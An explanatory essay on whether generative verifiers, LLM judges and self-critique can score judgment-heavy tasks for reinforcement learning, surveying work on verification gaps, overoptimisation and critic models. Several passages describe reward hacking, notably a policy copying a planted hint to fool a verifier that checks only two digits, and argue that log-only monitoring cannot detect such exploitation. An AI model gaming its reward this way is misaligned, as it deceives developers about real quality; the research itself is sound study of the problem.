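# Whether generative verifiers and self-critique can make judgment-heavy tasks checkable

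## What makes a task checkable?

A generative verifier is a language model that judges an output by writing out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When a model judges its own outputs this way, researchers call it self-critique. Both are of interest because reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in machine reasoning, needs something to score a model's attempts, and for many valuable tasks no program can do the scoring. For example, a program can tell whether a sum is right, but not whether an essay is persuasive or a research plan is worth a year of work.

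Reddy and Karmakar (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that gains in model performance cluster in tasks with a sound check that is easy to run, such as mathematics with known answers and code with tests. Whether a model's judgment could provide an equally dependable signal for other tasks depends a good deal on how "checkable" is defined.

### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It produces several responses to a prompt, something scores each response, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, describe a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation.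 The calculation doesn't depend on why a response received its reward. For example, if two of eight attempts at a problem are right, and right attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a value of about +1.7, which makes it more probable, and each wrong one gets about −0.6, which makes it less probable. If all eight attempts score the same, the values are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

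In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score by comparing the final answer with a *reference answer* known to be correct, or by running the policy's code against a test suite. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the score comes from a *judge*, a language model whose verdict serves as the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is closely related, but its scores come from a reward model that has learned to predict people's preferences. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe RLHF and RLAIF as still the main options where nobody can check quality directly.

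The border is less sharp than the names suggest. Even a numerical answer can take several forms (8/5 is also 1.6), and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that matching by rule becomes much harder in fields such as chemistry or law. But a language model can do the matching. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two models judge answers to college-level questions from 48 subjects, using reference answers written by experts. The two models' verdicts agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.87 (kappa corrects agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1). Both models also agreed strongly with human annotators on a sample of 500 answers.

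A task's subject does not make it hard to check. A law question with a model answer is nearly as easy to check as an arithmetic problem. *Judgment-heavy tasks* are hard to check because no program or answer key can settle how good an answer is, and experts may disagree.

### A number, a proof and a proposal

Anyone with the answer key can check a numerical answer with very little effort, and experts rarely disagree about the result. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several graders marked the same 18 questions and agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. Programs do make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unfamiliar format, but engineers can fix this problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical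 to the reference.

A proof in prose is good if each step follows. Whether each step follows is a matter of fact, but judging it takes a reader who knows the mathematics. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats expert grading as the gold standard but identifies its cost and slowness as the obstacle to research at scale. Translating the proof into a formal language such as Lean removes most of the doubt because a program can check every step, though someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

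Checking only the final answer is a poor substitute for checking the proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy, and OpenAI's o3 almost 30%, when a correct proof was also required. Their corpus also gives an idea of how much work expert grading takes. Thirteen judges, all former International Mathematical Olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, agreement should be (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which puts *p* at about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

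Harder material takes more work to grade. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, required 48 graders and over 1,000 hours. Graders also agree less on finer questions. In *IMProofBench*, agreement fell to 66.7% on whether a solution contained incorrect logic, though the sample was small.

Carrying out a research proposal is the closest we can come to settling whether it is good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out one natural language processing idea each. Each project took 103 hours on average and, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, cost roughly $2,700 before computing. Reviewers then spent about 52 minutes on each review of the finished projects. Scores given to the ideas alone only weakly predicted the scores given to the finished projects. On a ten-point scale of excitement, ideas from a language model dropped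 from 5.65 to 3.90 after execution, while human ideas barely changed (4.40 to 4.48). Even the later scores are opinions, based on short papers written within three months.

Few people will pay that much for a training signal, so the usual measure is what experts think of a proposal beforehand, but experts often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI safety researchers score proposals in their own field. On first reading, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% after researchers discussed their differences in pairs, counting only the judgments they felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it leaves out the cases where experts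 cannot tell which proposal is better. It also takes a lot of expert time, since Baig and colleagues allotted each researcher 150 minutes of rating and discussion for every fifteen proposals.

Other fields look similar. *Ideation Arena* (2026) drew on a panel of 105 experts and found 56.8% pairwise agreement on the overall quality of research ideas, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) surveys decades of work on grant review and finds modest agreement across disciplines and countries, which it attributes less to incompetence than to reviewers valuing different merits. It also notes that if reviewers agree only modestly with each other, no automated judge can be expected to agree with them much better.

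When two graders disagree about a proof, one of them has usually made a mistake, but two reviewers who disagree about a proposal may both be judging well. Someone designing a judge for proofs can therefore aim for correctness and treat expert grades as slightly noisy evidence of it, whereas for proposals they have to choose a blend of opinions for the judge to match.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

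The *verification gap* is how much less reliably people can check outputs in judgment-heavy domains than in easy ones. Reddy and Karmakar set three requirements for a good verifier: its acceptances should track the truth, running it should take far less work than producing a candidate answer, and a model trained against it should be unable to systematically win reward for false claims. They think only formally grounded domains have such verifiers today.

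A model's *generation-verification gap* is how much better it is at judging outputs than at producing them. As a simple example, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?". *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a formal version, in which the gap is positive when the verifier's pick from *n* responses is more likely to be correct than a single response. This definition presupposes a correct answer, so on a judgment-heavy task one can only measure the gap against somebody's opinion.

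There are decent reasons to expect such a gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that producing something good requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating a candidate does not, and that creative work widens the gap because the result has to be new as well as good. But it adds that the verifier in these domains is approximate. Using it to select outputs raises their expected quality but does not guarantee the quality of any single output.

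Closing either the generation-verification gap or the verification gap need not close the other. If readers approve of 30% of a model's essay drafts and 50% of the drafts it picks as the best of ten, its generation-verification gap is 20 points. If the model is then trained on its own picks until readers approve of half its first drafts and picking adds nothing, that gap has closed. The verification gap has not changed, because the model still accepts the bad essays it accepted before and nobody has a better way of spotting them. Conversely, publishing an answer key to a set of physics problems makes them easy to check without improving any model's judgment of its own work.

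Davidson and colleagues observed the gap closing in the first way. They taught eight open models invented facts, and the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. In most cases, the gap between the two skills then shrank as both approached their ceiling. A model can use this gap to improve itself, but doing so may close the gap.

### Right on a fixed set, or right under training

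"Checkable" can mean that a judge's verdicts match those of experts on a fixed set of outputs, or that the verdicts stay correct while a policy is trained to get more favorable ones. Training requires the second sense, but nearly all published accuracy figures concern the first.

The first sense would be enough if a judge's scores and true quality followed a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. Reddy and Karmakar prove that, in this case, keeping the highest-scoring of *N* candidates gives an expected gain in true quality that is *ρ* times the gain from a perfect judge. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gives half the gain of a perfect judge, and increasing *N* always helps. This holds because the judge's errors in the model are noise, unrelated to anything a candidate could contain.

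Errors with a pattern behave differently, and can make selection worse as the number of candidates grows. In a small experiment, the same authors searched for short computer programs that reproduce given outputs. One verifier ran each candidate, and the other was a statistical model that had learned to predict success from surface features, such as how often each instruction appeared. With a single candidate, both gave an average true score of 0.08. With 2,048 candidates, selection by running the programs reached 0.83. Selection by the learned verifier peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.10, even as the learned scores kept rising.

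Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found this curve earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised policies against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

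More preference data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. By that formula, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million increases that gain by about a fifth.

Accuracy on a fixed set can also be a poor guide to which judge to choose. Liu and colleagues found that judges that reason before scoring and judges that don't ended up fairly close in static agreement after fine-tuning, but had very different effects on the policies trained against them.

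### Why false positives matter most

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between two kinds of error. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right outputs that a judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs accepted. The first three rows below come from studies that Gupta and Joshi collect. The last is a calculation from *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), where a model accepted a proof only if none of eight readings found an error.

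| Checker and material | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, competition maths answers | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier, same benchmark | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Maths reward model, artificially corrupted solutions | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Language-model judge, proofs in prose | about 80% | about 7% | about 0.73 |

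(The last source gives a "false accept" figure of 8.7%, but this is the share of *accepted* proofs that human graders rejected, which is a different quantity. It is worth looking at the denominator whenever a paper quotes an error rate.)

The final column shows how much a policy can learn if the errors are random. Random false positives are equally likely for every wrong response, so they raise the average reward of all wrong responses equally, and subtracting the group average cancels this increase. The remaining signal is the true signal multiplied by the difference between the two rates. With a judge at 0.50, the policy therefore learns in the right direction, about half as fast as with a perfect judge.

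A false positive is far more harmful when it depends on something the policy can control, such as a stock phrase or a format. Each time the verifier accepts a wrong response with that feature, training reinforces it as much as a right one, so such responses become more common and are reinforced more often. A false negative withholds reward from good work, which slows learning and can lower the final result, but it doesn't reinforce bad work. A low initial rate of false positives can therefore be misleading. A feature that appears in one output in a thousand barely affects the results of a test on fixed outputs, but it may appear in nearly every output by the end of training.

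The result is *reward hacking*, in which the policy's score rises through errors in the reward while real quality stalls or falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) deliberately produced an extreme case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A small model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong, so copying it earned full reward. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct.

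Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, the developers could not have noticed from the training record that the verifier was accepting wrong responses. Their argument compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is right and one where some are wrong. The rewards are identical in both, so the updates and logs are too, and no monitor that reads only the logs can tell the worlds apart. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Gandhudi (2026) makes a similar complaint about rubrics and learned judges, arguing that outside mathematics and code nobody measures how far the verifier is from the true objective, so a reward that rises through real improvement looks the same as one that rises through a hack.

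The proof does not apply to anyone with another source of information about correctness, and a modest amount of such information can help a lot. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted responses for true correctness and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the final responses were right. Such an audit takes almost no effort for strings of digits, but it takes an expert's time for proofs. For research proposals, it takes either a hundred hours of work per idea or the opinions of people who, on first reading, agree with each other only slightly more often than chance.

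## How does a generative verifier reach a verdict?

The older kind of verifier outputs only a number. Developers build one by fine-tuning a language model as a classifier on solutions already marked right or wrong. The model computes a single internal value *z*, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for right solutions and towards 0 for wrong ones. Reward models for human preferences work similarly, but they are trained only to score the preferred response higher than the other. Both kinds of model give a score immediately, without first writing out any reasoning.

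An example in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows what a one-number verifier can miss. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for taking both. He saves $60 − $10 − $16 = $34. A model's solution applied the $10 price to the pair instead of to each service, so it subtracted $8 instead of $16 and arrived at $42. The one-number verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. A verifier that first wrote out its working found that the pair should cost $16, and gave the solution 0.0015.

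### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned language models to read a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and to answer correctly with "Yes" or "No". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the probability of "Yes".

With this change alone, the new verifiers did about as well as verifiers that output a single number, or slightly better. But a model that answers in text can also reason in text first. In the full version, it writes a rationale that checks the solution step by step before it answers, so the probability of "Yes" depends on the rationale as well as the solution.

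The model samples its words at random, so a second rationale may lead to a different score. Zhang and colleagues therefore usually sampled 32 rationales and averaged the scores. If four rationales lead to scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.70. Averaging reduces the third rationale's influence, which helps if that rationale contained a mistake but hurts if it was the only one to identify a real error. Averaging also doesn't help with an error that every rationale misses.

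The verifier learns from example rationales, which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote for the maths tasks. Keeping only the rationales that end in the right verdict still leaves many poor ones, because a guess is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues got better rationales by showing Gemini a solution with the correct final answer while it wrote. They left this solution out of the verifier's training input, so the verifier learned to check without a reference.

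"Generative Verifiers: Reward Modeling as Next-Token Prediction" tests its verifiers by best-of-*N* selection, in which a fixed model produces *N* solutions and the verifier picks one. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3% on string-manipulation tasks and from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Verifiers trained only on grade-school problems also raised the share on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%.

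These were large gains in 2024, but any decent verifier would have produced part of them. On a set of abstract algebra questions, single attempts solved 37.9%. Selecting among attempts with a one-number verifier raised this to 50%, and selecting with the reasoning verifier raised it to 53.5%, so over three-quarters of the improvement came from having a verifier of either kind. The reasoning verifier also needs much more computation. Picking the best of 32 solutions with 32 rationales each takes 1,024 written rationales per question, while the one-number verifier needs only 32 quick readings. On college mathematics, this raised the share solved from 53.0% to 56.1%, although even one rationale per solution could beat the one-number verifier.

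### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues' verifier learned by imitating rationales. Many later judges learn by reinforcement learning instead, earning reward for reaching the right verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two of Meta's Llama models this way, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, giving a reward of 1 if the verdict matched a label and 0 otherwise. Without example rationales to copy, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer for comparison, and recheck the responses.

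This makes judging itself a task with verifiable rewards, with the label serving as the answer key. For 5,000 mathematics prompts, Whitehouse and colleagues used known answers, so the worse response in each pair was one with a wrong result. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they had no known answers, so they had a language model alter the user's instruction and answer the altered version. That answer became the worse response to the original instruction. Such labels are easy to produce and probably mostly right, but they mainly teach a judge to notice when a response has answered a slightly different question, which is seldom the difference between a good essay and a mediocre one.

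The results are consistent with this worry. Training improved the 70-billion-parameter model mostly on the kind of material that an answer key can already check. Its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one response is objectively correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs labelled according to chatbot users' preferences. However, the smaller model gained about four points on both kinds of pair, and users' preferences are noisy enough to limit any judge's accuracy.

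Labels can also come from people's stated preferences, experts' grades (as for proofs) or a larger model. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model was given a reference answer for every question, so it only had to compare each response with that answer. Su and colleagues argue that judging without a reference is harder because it amounts to finding the first mistake in a response. Their small judge also needs the reference answer, and it may learn the larger model's mistakes along with its skill.

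Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a judge comparing two responses can easily reach the right verdict through an unreliable critique, since only two verdicts are possible. Training then reinforces the critique too. To address this, they train a helper model on 12,000 comparisons with human-written critiques to list the points a sound critique should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched (*m*), missing (*u*) or incorrect (*e*), and the critique scores 2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*). For example, a critique with three points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives a bonus proportional to this score, but only when its verdict is right.

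With a 12-billion-parameter judge, the bonus reduced the share of right verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 25.81% to 17.14%. A critique counted as unreliable if another language model rated it as sharing no more than half of its core argument with a human's critique of the same pair. Where experts value different merits, some of these critiques may express a different but defensible view.

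### Scoring one output or comparing two

A *pointwise* judge scores one response, for instance from 0 to 10, while a *pairwise* judge picks the better of two. Preferences between two responses are easier to collect than scores, so Whitehouse and colleagues trained their pointwise judges on the same pairs as the pairwise ones. The pointwise judge scored the two responses separately and received a reward if the better response got the higher score. This teaches the judge to rank responses correctly, but it doesn't make a score of 7 correspond to any particular level of quality.

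A pairwise judge's verdict can flip when the two responses swap places, which is called *position bias*. Pointwise judges cannot flip, but they can give both responses the same score. The table shows how often each happened on the pairs with an objectively correct response. A pairwise judge counts as right only if it picks the better response in both orders. The last column, calculated from the other two, counts each flip or tie as half right.

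| Judge | Right | Flipped or tied | Right, with flips and ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8 billion parameters | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Pointwise, 8 billion parameters | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise, 70 billion parameters | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| Pointwise, 70 billion parameters | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Whitehouse and colleagues use the stricter measure in the first column and conclude that pointwise judging does better. But this measure is stricter for pairwise judges, because one that guesses at random is right in both orders only a quarter of the time, while a pointwise judge that gives random scores is right nearly half the time. The difference almost disappears in the last column, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either design here.

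Token use may be a better reason to prefer pointwise judges. The pairwise judges wrote around 500 tokens per verdict, and the pointwise judges wrote 300 to 400. To rank eight responses to a prompt, a pointwise judge needs eight verdicts, or about 2,800 tokens. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 verdicts and about 28,000 tokens, and the judge has to read two responses each time. Comparing seven of the responses with the eighth, in both orders, would take only about 7,000 tokens, but the ranking would then depend heavily on which response the others are compared with.

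### Critics

A verdict is enough to set a reward, but a person checking an output or a model improving it needs to know what is wrong. A *critique model*, or critic, points out specific faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned models at OpenAI on human-written critiques of summaries. Reviewers who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws in a summary than unassisted reviewers did.

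The reviewers might have been accepting false complaints, so the researchers also asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw its writer knew about. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers considered about the same share of the reviewers' complaints valid in both cases (71% and 73%).

Saunders and colleagues also compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. One used the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether a summary had flaws, and the other used people's ratings of how severe the flaws described in its written critiques were. The yes-or-no judgments worked better, and the gap did not clearly shrink with larger models. So a model can detect a flaw that it fails to put into words, and someone who reads only the critique may miss it.

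*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded what they had changed, and then ranked several critiques of the modified code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The inserted bugs were important because they gave contractors something definite to check a critique against. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

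On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, although the human reviewers had typically spent about fifty minutes on each. But critiques that caught more bugs also tended to invent more. A judge that relied on such a critic would accept bad code when the critic missed bugs and reject good code when it invented them. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but did not know which balance would be best for training a policy, because testing this was too expensive. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

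Both projects needed people to write or rate critiques. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at avoiding this by rewarding a critic for the effect of its critique. One model, the actor, answers a mathematics question. The critic comments on the answer, the actor revises it, and the critic receives a reward if the revised answer is right.

Although this rewards critiques for being useful, the critics remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the simplest reward, they became too cautious and left many wrong answers uncorrected. When the reward favoured turning wrong answers into right ones, they became too aggressive and were more likely to spoil right answers. The reward allows both faults. For example, a critic that calls a right answer wrong is still rewarded if the actor ignores the criticism.

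Xi and colleagues addressed this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it also earns reward for the revised answer. A smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model help it keep what it learned. On MATH, a 3-billion-parameter actor got 36.9% of answers right without a critic. The best earlier method, which rewarded only the revised answer, raised this to 46.1%, and its critic's verdicts were right 69.3% of the time. The two-stage method reached 48.6%, with verdicts right 82.8% of the time. When the researchers supplied perfect verdicts and had the critic only give advice, accuracy reached 53.3%, so mistaken verdicts still lowered accuracy by almost five points. Both stages need a known answer to every training question.

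### Self-critique

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could improve their answers by self-critique, without special training for it or outside information. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's figures come from only 200 questions, but accuracy also fell in the other three models.

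Huang and colleagues found that some earlier papers reporting gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. They also found that having copies of a model criticise each other worked less well than a simple vote using the same number of responses. With nine responses per question, debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0%, while a vote among independent answers reached 88.2%.

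Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to properly judge their own reasoning. The accuracy of the first answers also matters. If a share *a* of them are right, and revision repairs a fraction *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction *s* of the right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*r* − *as*. At GPT-4's initial accuracy of 0.955, repairing every wrong answer would add 4.5 percentage points, while spoiling one right answer in twenty would subtract 4.8. To break even, GPT-4 would have had to repair wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

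Several later papers are more favourable to self-correction. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the model always chooses its most probable next token. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell when Huang and colleagues tested two of their models under these conditions and told them that the answer might be correct or incorrect.

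Models can also recover from errors that researchers plant in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found this even in models not trained as reasoning models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 42.7% of errors planted in grade-school problems and 81.9% of those in competition problems. DeepSeek's R1 models did so in under 6% of the grade-school cases, yet in 55% to 78% of cases they reached the right final answer while leaving the error uncorrected in their written reasoning. If judges behave similarly, their rationales may not fully show how they reached their verdicts.

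A planted error is probably an easier test than one of the model's own, since the model was not inclined to make it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggested that the errors strong models still make are deeper and harder to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, particularly on complex reasoning, but add little to reasoning models and take a lot of time.

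Training has made a clearer difference. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. They then tested the trained and original models on judging a different model's solutions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged 45.6% correctly before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to judge. At 3 billion parameters, learning to solve lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%, while learning to judge raised it to 65.7%. At 7 billion, accuracy was almost the same after learning to solve (68.8%) as after learning to judge (69.5%), so the advantage of training specifically for judgment may be smaller in larger models.

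Learning to judge also improved the models' own solutions. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge solutions solved 38.4% of problems, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve them. The model trained as a judge used about a quarter as many tokens. In all these experiments, a program labelled the training solutions by comparing their final answers with an answer key. To train a model this way to judge its own essays, developers would first need graders, or another judge, whose verdicts they had reason to trust.

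## Why might better verifiers close the gap, and why might they not?

Optimists hope that a verifier trained on tasks with known answers can also grade essays and other work that has no known answers, so that developers need few or no expert graders. If this works, reinforcement learning could improve models' writing and research planning as it has improved their mathematics and code.

### Why so much depends on verification

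In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the verdicts correlate closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed.

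"Proportional" is loose, since there is no unit for measuring verifiability. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and most of these are easy to verify. But he also notes that benchmarks that are hard to score seldom become popular, so this evidence includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

A language-model judge gives almost any task three of the five properties, because it is fairly fast, can run in many copies, and can give scores. It is still unclear whether its verdicts track quality, and no judge can create agreement among experts who disagree. Verdicts also need to stay correct once a policy trains against them, which the list doesn't include.

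Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or tests. A good general verifier would be the most ambitious version of this advance work, since developers would build it once and use it on many tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, makes a similar argument. In a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he writes that a model can practise a task if it can start new attempts, make many of them, and have an automated process reward each one. For other tasks, Karpathy thinks developers must rely on imitation or hope that skills generalise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*.

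By April 2026, Karpathy had added that a model's abilities depend on what companies choose to train it on (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). For example, he suspects GPT-4 improved at chess partly because OpenAI included more chess data. If he is right, verifiability explains only part of why models improve faster at some tasks than others, and a better verifier would help only if companies chose to use it.

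### The optimist's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Judging an output is easier than producing it.
2. A judge becomes more accurate when it spends more computation on each verdict.
3. Judging skill learned on tasks with known answers carries over to tasks without them.
4. A verifier and a policy can improve each other over repeated rounds of training.

Carry-over probably matters most, because the other three could all be true of mathematics without helping anyone grade an essay.

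The usual example of a task that is easy to judge is a Sudoku puzzle, which takes much longer to solve than to check. But Wei also gives examples where checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, while finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Many research proposals are more like the diet than the Sudoku. Davidson and colleagues observe that work on self-improving models mostly assumes, without stating it, that models judge better than they generate, and they cite research documenting cases where the reverse is true.

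A verifier's specific criticisms are often easier to check than its approval. If it points out that a proposed study has no control group, a reader can confirm this in a minute. Accepting the study implies that it has no serious flaw, which is much harder to confirm because the reader has to look for every kind of flaw.

A theoretical result gives some support to the view that better verifiers could close the gap. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model can learn to verify responses without learning to generate correct ones, even when it derives its scores from the probabilities a language model assigns to a response. A model that writes mediocre essays could therefore still learn to judge essays well. The proof doesn't cover where the training labels would come from.

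More computation can let a judge read an essay repeatedly or think longer during each reading, but only longer thinking is likely to help much with systematic errors, so the case for better verifiers closing the gap depends on it. Suppose a judge reads each essay nine times and goes with the majority. If a single reading accepts a bad essay 30% of the time, the majority will accept it about 10% of the time, but if a single reading accepts it 80% of the time, the majority will accept it about 98% of the time. Repeated readings make the verdicts more consistent, whichever way the judge leans. Thinking longer might change which way the judge leans, for example by turning up a counterargument that a quick reading would have missed.

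A judge trained on mathematics might well get better at spotting contradictions, unsupported steps and answers to the wrong question. This skill could carry over to essays and proposals, which can have the same flaws. It is less clear why the training would make the judge better at telling whether a research question is worth asking.

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he expects companies to train models on small, automatically scored pieces of AI research, such as reaching a target level of performance with less training. He expects "pretty good, but not amazing" transfer from these tasks to AI research more broadly. Patel was more doubtful, objecting that AI had produced impressive specific results in mathematics, such as counterexamples to conjectures, but no new theory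 on the scale of group theory. He added that new ways of thinking about a problem take longer to verify. Greenblatt replied that models were already producing small conceptual advances, and that founding a field lies further along the same continuum.

They were mostly discussing whether models can learn to do research, which is a different skill from judging it. But Greenblatt thinks models' research taste is improving too, and taste is close to what a judge of proposals would need. His optimism depends heavily on the claim that much of AI research is verifiable, so it gives less reason to be optimistic about essays.

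The policy and the verifier could improve each other in a loop. As the policy gets better, its outputs contain subtler faults, which give the verifier harder cases to train on. The improved verifier can then penalise those faults. DeepSeek trained its proof-writing model DeepSeekMath-V2 in roughly this way. According to the AI news site The Decoder, an earlier OpenAI project trained a verifier to recognise wrong answers even when a model had generated them to fool it.

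Such a loop may stop improving without outside help. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the generation-verification gap as a kind of potential energy that drives improvement. In this theory, a model's solving and verifying abilities both change more slowly as the gap shrinks, and the gap may never reach zero. Further improvement would then require giving the verifier something the policy hasn't already absorbed, such as fresh expert grades or more computation per verdict.

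### What OpenAI's researchers claimed

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a Google model each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by writing correct proofs for five of the six problems. In a post reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Noam Brown, one of three researchers in OpenAI's core team, wrote that OpenAI had developed techniques that made language models "a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks".

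In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown called these techniques general purpose and said OpenAI had used them in other systems or planned to. His colleague Alexander Wei (not the Wei of verifier's law) said progress on hard-to-verify tasks was one of the early signs that excited the team.

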